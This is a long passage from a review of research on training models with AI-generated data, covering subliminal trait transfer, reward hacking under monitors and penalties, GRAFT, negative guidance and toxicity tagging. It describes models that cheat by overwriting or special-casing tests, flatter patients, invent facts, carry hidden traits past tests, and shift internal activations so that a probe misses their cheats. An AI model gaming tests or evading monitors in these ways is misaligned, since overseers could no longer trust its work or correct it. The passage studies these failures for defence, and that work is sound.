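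A favourite-animal test may also overstate what passes from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher told to love cats and 8% for the original model. The attitude did pass on for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. So in some cases the student mainly learns to mention a topic more often, whatever the teacher's attitude to it.

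### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Suppose fine-tuning turned the base model into the teacher by changing its weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by

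ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the trait changed them by (3, 1). If the output on number tasks responds to the weights in the proportions (1, 2), the teacher's output changes by 3 + 2 = 5. The student's weights then move in the direction (5, 10), which has a positive dot product with (3, 1) even though the task is unrelated to the trait. If the teacher was produced by a single small step that lowered some loss, such as the error on texts praising owls, the student's step can't raise that loss.

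The overlap is a square only because the teacher and student share the same J. A student with different weights has a different J, so its step could just as easily point away from the trait.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies only near the shared starting point and doesn't ensure that a long training run stays aligned with the teacher. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for that case, in which the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations and the student learns a similar vector.

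### Faithful paraphrases

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences, which developers are more likely to train on than random numbers. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt about loving a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers dropped any that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word from a list related to the animal. A third model later rechecked the accepted paraphrases for dolphins and eagles and rejected only about 2%.

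They then trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each. Compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt, the preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1. The increases for elephants and wolves were less than 3 points, and the increase for owls wasn't statistically significant.

In another version, the sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference for the animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. But the insults had little effect of their own, since training students on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of them didn't lower the preference for dolphins. The experiment therefore shows that negative content doesn't block the signal, but not that the signal can outweigh content that would otherwise lower the preference.

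Choosing among existing texts can pass on a trait too. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, a method that starts with an ordinary dataset of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt telling a model that it loves owls increases the model's leaning towards the preferred answer, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. A student trained on those pairs can come to prefer owls, although the teacher wrote none of the text. A model that filters data could in principle pass on its own traits through what it keeps, though any effect would probably be weaker because an ordinary verifier doesn't search for such pairs.

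### Ten filtered generations

Vo and colleagues repeated the number experiment over ten generations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, until it mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on filtered numbers from its predecessor. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

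The decline may be faster in general, since the researchers picked two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' outputs passed the filter. Among eight teachers whose training differed only in the random seed, the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One of the eight answered mostly in words, so the format filter removed nearly all of its data and left too few examples to pass on the trait.

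The tenth generation also shows how a test can miss a trait. When the researchers removed the default system prompt used in training, the students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction the trait had shifted the teachers' activations. When the researchers added a student's shift to the original model, again without the system prompt, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers.

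### The LoRA objection

Most experiments on open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, the rank r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

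Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* likewise reports that full fine-tuning did not pass on the trait in three model families. If the effect depended on LoRA, it would matter much less for developers who train all of a model's weights.

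Nief and colleagues also found that how often a student showed the trait depended on context. A student trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

Later experiments resolve most of the objection about LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues point out that Nief's team used the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one only 3%. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, independently found transfer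 under full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M.

Feng and Springer's team suggest that a flexible student can memorise a small dataset, while a constrained one has to find a simple change that accounts for all the examples, and the trait is such a change. More data makes memorising harder. High-rank students picked up the trait less from forty passes through 10,000 examples than from two passes through 25,800 different ones. A developer who generates more filtered data from the same teacher could therefore strengthen the trait.

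These results show that the effect can occur without LoRA, but not that it is common in practice. The researchers reported each student at the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly, and all the data came from one teacher with a single exaggerated preference. Nief's finding about context still stands, and this dependence on context makes the trait less likely to appear in everyday use and easier to miss in testing.

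### Between different models

The evidence for transfer between unrelated models is much weaker. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, but a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

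Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on filtered numbers and did find some transfer. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column of the table gives the median gain among those students only, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
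|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the 14% is well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. But the typical gain is small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

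Transfer between model families is stronger with ordinary text. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher told to favour a target such as the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. A language model that had been given the target then removed every answer in which it found even a subtle hint of it. Students from other families still acquired the preference. According to Feng, Springer and colleagues, later investigation found faint traces in the remaining text that people and language models could often recognise. A better content filter might therefore catch much of what passes between families, while transfer without recognisable traces mostly requires related models.

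Related models are common in practice, though. For instance, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 trained an earlier checkpoint on filtered outputs from a later version of the same model, which is close to the setup in which subliminal learning works best.

### Filters that look for the signal itself

In number data, much of the signal that carries a trait is concentrated in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues compared number sequences from teacher models with different favourite animals, each of which always output its most likely next token. The sequences were nearly identical except at a small set of "divergence tokens". Excluding these tokens from training largely prevented the trait from transferring, but finding them requires several alternative teachers for comparison.

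*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests whether data attribution can find the responsible data without those extra teachers. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. An example's gradient is the change in the weights that would make the model predict that example better. If this change would also make the model more likely to answer "dog" when asked for its favourite animal, the example gets a high score. The researchers tested three versions of this method on three open models, with three animals each.

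The best version, EK-FAC, also corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in different directions. With Qwen2.5-3B, training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on the whole dataset. The scores were much less informative for elephants. Removing entire number sequences instead of single tokens was even less reliable. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the effects of EK-FAC's highest- and lowest-scoring sequences were statistically indistinguishable. The method also needs example answers that show the trait, so a developer has to know which trait to look for.

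Rewriting the data gives mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites an earlier test in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired the trait in many configurations. The choice of rewriting model would also matter, since the paraphrases in Gisler's study carried the trait of the model that wrote them.

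Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, use a method called STIFLE to search for a trait without knowing what it is. STIFLE examines the changes in a student's weights instead of the text. One teacher produces datasets for several tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the base model. The copies learn different skills, but the trait should change their weights in much the same way every time, so STIFLE looks for a direction of weight change that is consistent across the copies.

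Suppose three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 2, 5 and 5 along a skill's direction. The average change is mostly along the skill's direction, at 4 compared with 1 for the trait. In this simple case, STIFLE divides each average by the variance of the three changes, which gives 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill, so the result lies almost entirely along the trait's direction.

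The researchers used ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries. For each test, they estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the copy of the model trained on the tenth. In the cases they tested, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Changing the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can use this method to identify the trait.

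STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE only on animal preferences in one model with rank-8 LoRA. They left open whether it would find a backdoor, since a backdoor might not affect every dataset in the same way.

### Testing the model that made the data

A content filter can ensure that a dataset contains few visible examples of whatever its detector recognises. This is worth doing, since a student model would probably learn more from open praise of owls than from numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls. But filtering doesn't guarantee that the student will be free of the teacher's traits, because the same data can have almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another.

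Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping a record of which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. In the owl experiment, a few questions to the teacher would reveal a preference that can't be found by reading thousands of its number sequences. The record would have to include the system prompt, because the teacher was an ordinary model whose preference came entirely from that prompt. It should also name the base model, which indicates how likely invisible transfer is, and any model that selected or rewrote the data.

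Testing the source model can also miss traits. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably miss a backdoor, and Vo's tenth-generation students would have passed a test run without their usual system prompt. No one has tested whether a model that no longer shows a trait can still pass it on. A developer can reduce the risk by testing under the same prompts that generated the data, checking the model's ancestors, and generating data with a model from a different family.

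This works only for data with a known source, which excludes most of a web crawl. But web text comes from many different models, so it probably transmits any one model's hidden traits poorly.

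## Experiments that drop flagged episodes from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data as it learns, so each decision to keep or drop a rollout affects later rollouts. In a typical experiment, a model attempts coding tasks and a monitor flags the attempts that cheat. The researchers either drop the flagged rollouts or penalise them. Dropping samples is common, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites several projects that used it to reduce reward hacking.

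Unlike screening, a penalty makes the model less likely to repeat a flagged rollout. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. It cheats once and solves the problem once, earning 3.5 points each time, and fails twice, earning 0.5 points each time. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The table shows how far each attempt's reward is from the average.

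| | Cheat | Correct solution | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Screening | no update | +2 | −1 |
| Penalty of 3 points | −0.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |

Screening can fail because the monitor mislabels some rollouts, because the remaining rollouts contain related behaviour that the label doesn't cover, or because nothing in them discourages cheating. Better labels fix only the first of these problems.

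### A coding task with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems. Before training, it could solve about 20% of them. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt named the test function. A program could overwrite that function by defining its own with the same name, but the prompt did not suggest doing so.

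The researchers ran each experiment ten times, with the problems in different orders. Each run had 400 training steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. They counted a run as reward hacking if cheating rollouts eventually outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's answers became useless. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as reward hacking.

The researchers tested monitors that included a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, acting as a judge. They also tested the true labels, which they could compute because they knew the loophole, and versions of those labels with random errors. They used the monitors to apply a fixed penalty, to apply a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, or to screen episodes.

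### Screening with perfect labels

When the researchers screened with the true labels, reward hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs. The labels marked a rollout as a hack only if the program replaced the tests and was wrong. Programs that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data and earned the full reward. Programs whose attempt to cheat failed also stayed in the data, but earned only the half point for compiling. In one run that Wong and colleagues examined, these two kinds eventually made up most of the rollouts that passed the screen.

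Screening may even have made replacing the tests look useful. Suppose half of 100 rollouts replace the tests, and 10 programs in each half are correct. Of the 40 wrong programs that replace the tests, 35 pass the replacement tests, so the screen removes them. Among the remaining rollouts, 10 of the 15 that replace the tests are correct, compared with 10 of the 50 that don't. Training on these rollouts would encourage the model to replace the tests, even though doing so never helped it solve a problem. With a 3-point penalty, those 35 programs would stay in the comparison and earn the same 0.5 as other wrong answers, so replacing the tests would have no advantage.

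*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, used three runs of 200 steps, and the danger was hard to see in its results. Models trained with true-label screening cheated on 0.9% of test problems, compared with about 0% under a true-label penalty. Both groups solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. But failed attempts to cheat were already becoming more common under screening, so a short trial could make screening look safer than it is.

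Screening out every program that replaces the tests would probably have worked better, but a developer can write that rule only after discovering the loophole. Wong and colleagues instead suggest combining screening with a monitor that flags aggressively, so that it also catches most attempts.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

A label that covers only the final answer can also miss a problem in the reasoning before it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples, as in rejection sampling. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by including a special case for the wrong one.

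The researchers used a system prompt instructing the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and 28% of its answers cheated in this way. They sampled ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. They used a language model to remove any remaining cheats, then checked the data by hand and removed two or three more. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 honest examples that were left, without the original system prompt.

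The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, cheating became less common. Training without the prompt probably increased cheating because the honest answers often followed reasoning about how to satisfy the tests. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Without the system prompt, the model learned to reason this way unprompted.

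Subliminal learning might also have contributed, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high initial rates of cheating, cheated less. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it. Subliminal learning therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, unless all these models are closely related.

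Training on the answers alone would test more directly whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but did not report doing it. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. The result matters most for developers who generate data under one prompt and train under another, because a filter that checks only answers would miss the effect.

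### Cheating that passes the tests

A filter that keeps every output that passes the tests also keeps every output that passes by cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and returns both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by altering the files.

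The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. The teacher occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the kept transcripts were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned student models on this data, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

Eight models went through reinforcement learning without seeing the transcripts, and only two learned to cheat. The other six were then fine-tuned on the transcripts and went through reinforcement learning again. Their cheating rates were near zero after fine-tuning, so a test at that point would have found little wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to a similar level in Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

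When the researchers used a perfect filter to remove every cheating transcript before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. This was the best result of any method they tried on that model.

This result probably differs from Wong's perfect-label result because the cheating had a different source. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't discovered the cheat without the transcripts, so removing those that showed cheating removed its source. In Wong's task, the model found the loophole in every unmonitored run. Clean transcripts also wouldn't be enough for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat in about 60% of its attempts without seeing any transcripts.

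Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in sets of 2,000 transcripts. Students generally started cheating sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Even with a 5% share, or 100 cheats, Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time, although it had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many cheats. The proportion of cheats may therefore matter more than their number, though the two sets also differed in the total amount of training. If the proportion does matter more, a filter that wrongly discards honest transcripts while letting cheats through could make the problem worse.

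The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor judged to be cheating rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. These figures are approximate because the monitor's judgements agreed moderately to substantially, but not fully, with people's.

### What a penalty adds, and what it costs

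A penalty can discourage cheating even when the monitor misses some of it, if cheating gets less reward on average than an honest attempt. In Wong's task, a cheat gets a reward of 0.5 if a monitor catches it and 3.5 if not, so the average is 0.8 when the monitor is right 90% of the time. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt gets about 1.25 on average when the model solves 35% of problems, after accounting for wrongful penalties.

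By the same calculation, cheating earns a higher average reward than honest attempts on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. In one run of the earlier study, training continued to reinforce cheating despite a 90%-accurate monitor, because cheats received an average reward of 0.8 while most honest failures received 0.5.

Easier problems reduce reward hacking because honest attempts earn more reward. When Wong and colleagues used problems with a starting success rate of 49% instead of 20%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in reward hacking fell from 100% to 60%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average.

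The arithmetic is less reliable for real monitors, whose mistakes follow patterns. Most runs penalised using the basic probe or judge still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, despite similar or lower accuracy. More generally, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that penalising or filtering with an imperfect monitor can leave mainly the misbehaviour that the monitor misses. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work. Four judges scored similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate during it.

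Stronger penalties suppress more cheating but can also make runs collapse or cause the probe to miss more cheats. When Wong and colleagues doubled the proportional penalty from the probe, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. In a run with a very sensitive probe, the model never cheated, but its internal activations changed in a way that wasn't visible in its outputs. Afterwards the probe caught only 48% of a set of known cheats, down from 89%.

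Screening avoided this change in activations in the probe runs, although some of those runs still ended in reward hacking. It brought no benefit with judges. In the earlier study, which had equal numbers of screening and penalty runs, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with cheating rates above 20%. Screening did preserve 2.3 percentage points more coding ability at equal monitor accuracy. Its other weakness was that heavy flagging left few rollouts in each update. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of the rollouts, and the cheats it missed came to dominate the rest.

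Wong and colleagues then combined their best ideas in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, a patient's question came with a suggested answer that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong answer. Screening with a probe, together with easier questions and a lower threshold, reduced this sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of models trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points.

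The lower threshold discarded a lot of good data. In validation, it raised the share of sycophantic answers the probe caught from 18% to 75%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. The model could still learn because it kept generating new answers, whereas filtering a fixed dataset would permanently remove the wrongly flagged examples.

In the other task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward overvalued detail, which encouraged the model to invent facts. An improved judge reduced this kind of reward hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe, with screening, reduced it by only 9. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, and screening worked slightly worse than a penalty. These results all come from one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning, so the best choice could differ for larger reasoning models.

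Penalties worked better in Countdown-Code, where cheating requires altering a file and a simple file comparison can catch it. Penalties brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate below 20% while the model kept getting better at finding real solutions. A strict instruction not to alter the tests also suppressed cheating, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

### Learning from flagged rollouts in a removable part

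Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT as an alternative to both screening and penalties. The monitor determines which of the model's parameters a rollout can change and does not affect the reward. GRAFT is a form of gradient routing, which directs the updates from different examples to different parts of a network.

The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength to make up for the missing half of the update. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter, which ideally removes the cheating. They also train the model with the forget adapter switched off, usually on separate tasks that have no loophole, to make sure the model works without it.

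Because a flagged cheat still earns its full reward, training doesn't favour cheats that the monitor misses. Unflagged cheats can still change the retain adapter, so the method depends on them being rare or on most of what the model learns from them going into the forget adapter. In the main experiment they stayed rare, apparently because the model was already earning its reward from a kind of cheating that the monitor could detect.

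That experiment used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, with a monitor that recognised only one kind of cheating. The starting model had already trained on o4-mini's transcripts and cheated in 4.7% of attempts. With both adapters active, the trained model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the total cheating rate fell to 1.6%, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. Training with a penalty from the same monitor instead left the cheating rate at about 26%. When the researchers let every rollout update both adapters and then deleted one, the rate was about 22%, so deleting an adapter isn't enough without the routing.

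Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of longer coding tasks. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and the monitor had labelled only a fifth of those. The researchers then explicitly told each model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks, the same as before training. Perfect filtering kept the model from learning to cheat more, but the honest transcripts did not make it less willing to cheat than it already was.

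This result comes from one training run per method, and its implications for ordinary use are less clear. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%. Ward and colleagues also point out that ignoring an explicit instruction isn't always desirable.

GRAFT often teaches the intended task less well than a penalty does. If the model cheats in every rollout, it has no honest work to learn from, and some useful skills may end up in the forget adapter, which the researchers delete. In tests on six toy tasks with a much smaller model, performance fell to near zero on two tasks when the researchers skipped the training done with the forget adapter switched off. The researchers also chose settings where penalties fail, and their reinforcement learning experiments used simple programmed monitors. It remains open whether routing works as well with the language-model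 judges that developers are more likely to use.

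## Experiments that feed flagged outputs back into training

GRAFT trains on flagged rollouts and then deletes much of what the model learned from them. Other methods make lasting use of flagged items, either as examples of what to avoid or as ordinary training data with a label attached. Reuse keeps information that a filter would discard, but it also makes wrong flags more harmful. Wrongly filtering out a good item removes one example from the next model's training data, whereas using that item as a negative example trains the model away from something it should do.

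### Steering an image generator away from its own pictures

Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, improved image generators using pictures the generators had made. At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model computes a score, which is the direction of change that would make the picture more probable. The researchers generated pictures with a base model, fine-tuned a copy of the model on them, and then generated new pictures with a combination of the two scores:

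(1 + ω) × base model's score − ω × copy's score

The number ω sets the strength of this negative guidance. Training a model on its own pictures exaggerates its errors, so steering away from the copy should correct some of them.

For example, suppose the real data follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, the base model has learned a variance of 0.9, and the copy's variance has shrunk further to 0.8. The score of a bell curve is inversely proportional to its variance, so with ω at 0.8 the combination is 1.8/0.9 − 0.8/0.8 = 1, which gives the correct variance. With ω at 2, the variance would be 1.2, which is too large.

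On ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, the base model's Fréchet Inception Distance was 2.56 (lower is better). Fine-tuning it on 1.5 million of its own pictures raised the distance to 6.07. Negative guidance, which instead steers the base model away from a copy trained on those pictures, lowered the distance to 1.73. On three other datasets, negative guidance reduced it by 32% to 57%. The method doubles the computation needed for each picture because two models have to run, though the researchers describe ways to reduce this.

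A filter that dropped the generated pictures would have lost the information about how the model's output differs from real data. But a rival method, Autoguidance, gets a useful bad model without generated pictures. It steers away from a smaller model with less training, and it did better on the same ImageNet test, with a distance of 1.34.

The researchers also tested whether negative guidance keeps a self-consuming loop from degrading. Each generation trained on 1,000 real points from a two-dimensional bell curve, mixed with synthetic points from the previous generation. With 125 synthetic points per generation, the error settled at 1.71 times the first generation's under ordinary training and stayed near its original level under negative guidance. With 1,000 synthetic points, the ratios were 6.69 under ordinary training and 1.20 under negative guidance. These results use the best value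 of ω, which the researchers could find because they knew the true distribution.

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, apply the same idea to the model's weights, so only one model has to run afterwards. They fine-tune a copy on generated pictures, measure how each weight changed, and move the original weights in the opposite direction. The image generator xAR-L improved from 1.28 to 1.02 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, with 0.36% more training compute. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) reduces the compute further by leaving the main model unchanged and training only a small added component on the generated pictures.

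Neon works because most sampling methods favour typical pictures, so training on their outputs narrows the range of pictures a model produces, and reversing that change widens it. With a sampling method that favours unusual pictures, the theory predicts that reversing the change would harm a good model. The developer also has to choose how far to reverse the change. The reported scores use the distance that worked best in a comparison with real pictures, so tuning still requires reference data.

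In all these experiments, the developers knew which pictures were synthetic because they had just generated them. A developer who used an origin detector to collect synthetic pictures from the web would include some real photographs by mistake. If the detector often mistook one kind of real photograph, such as studio portraits, for synthetic pictures, negative guidance would steer the model away from generating pictures of that kind.

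### Learning from wrong answers

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested the value of the mathematical solutions that rejection sampling throws away. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of the standard collections GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). They fine-tuned open models with 7 billion parameters on these, then had the models solve the same problems.

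Training on the models' own correct solutions was about as useful as doubling the amount of data from GPT-4 and Gemini. But adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made results worse. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it accepted solutions with wrong or irrelevant steps, and the next model learned those steps. When the researchers deliberately inserted more such steps, the retrained model did worse than the model that had written the solutions.

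One way to use a wrong solution is to pair it with a right one and train the model to prefer the right one, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Setlur and colleagues found that DPO with arbitrary pairs didn't improve on the fine-tuned model, because this approach treats every step of a wrong solution as bad.

Suppose a problem asks how many eggs each person gets if two people share three boxes of 12 after six eggs break. A model multiplies 3 by 12 to get 36, adds 6 instead of subtracting it, and halves the result to get 21. Only the addition is a mistake, but training against the whole solution would also discourage the halving.

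To find the mistake, the researchers had the model continue several times from each step of a wrong solution and estimated how often it could still reach the right answer. They cut the solution off at the first step with the lowest estimated chance of success and used only the part up to there as the rejected example. In the egg problem, this leaves out the halving. The multiplication appears in both the right and the wrong solution, so its effect cancels out. This method performed similarly to using eight times as much synthetic data.

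Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained models on wrong answers alone. They used reinforcement learning on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts per problem. One version rewarded only correct attempts, and another penalised only incorrect ones. They then measured how often at least one of k attempts was right, for k up to 256. A high score at large k requires varied solutions.

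With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct attempts improved single-attempt accuracy, but the model did worse than before training when given more than eight attempts. Penalising wrong attempts also improved single-attempt accuracy, and the model remained at least as good as the original even at 256 attempts. With Qwen3-4B, penalties alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning with both signals. Rewards alone brought no improvement.

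The difference comes from how rewards and penalties shift probability. Suppose a model starts a problem with algebra 30% of the time, a diagram 20% of the time and a guess 50% of the time, and both algebra and the diagram can work. Rewarding a successful algebraic solution makes both the diagram and the guess less likely. Penalising a wrong guess makes algebra and the diagram more likely, roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. This preserves variety, but it helps only if the model already has a good method. Both models in this experiment were already good at mathematics.

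*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that near misses are much better for training than random wrong answers, and describes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. But a verifier probably also makes most of its mistakes on near misses. For example, a verifier that compares answers as text might reject "1/2" because the reference answer is "0.5". Filtering out that solution would only lose a correct example, while training against it would discourage correct reasoning.

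### Tagging flagged text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested labels for flagged text on models with 124 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. They used a toxicity classifier to tag each sentence of the training data as "good" or "bad", placing the tag before the sentence. To generate text with the trained model, they started its output with the "good" tag.

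The average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Filtering out the most toxic documents gave the second-lowest score. In two similar experiments, on personal information and badly formatted code, filtering damaged the models' general abilities more than any other method, measured by how far their output differed from a much larger model's. Tagging avoided most of this damage because the model still learned from all the text.

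The comparison isn't entirely fair to filtering, since the filter removed whole documents while the tags marked single sentences. A filter that removed single sentences might have lost less. The researchers also measured toxicity with the same classifier that had assigned the tags, so they couldn't detect toxic text that the classifier consistently missed.

Tagging risks leaking toxic text, because the model learns to write it as well as avoid it, and anyone who can choose the tag can ask for it. Even with the good tag in place, an automated search for hostile prompts kept finding ones that produced more toxic replies, with no sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

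One weakness of the tag is that it is in the same text as everything else the model reads. A language model uses the preceding text to predict what kind of text comes next, so a few rude sentences make further rudeness more likely. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give the model its labels through a separate channel that the text can't change. They replace the two tags with 844 features of meaning, which the developer can ask for or rule out. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted hostile prompts that worked against other ways of steering comparable models. With so many features, a developer doesn't have to decide before training which kinds of text to flag. But the features come from another language model's activations, so anything that model fails to represent has no label.

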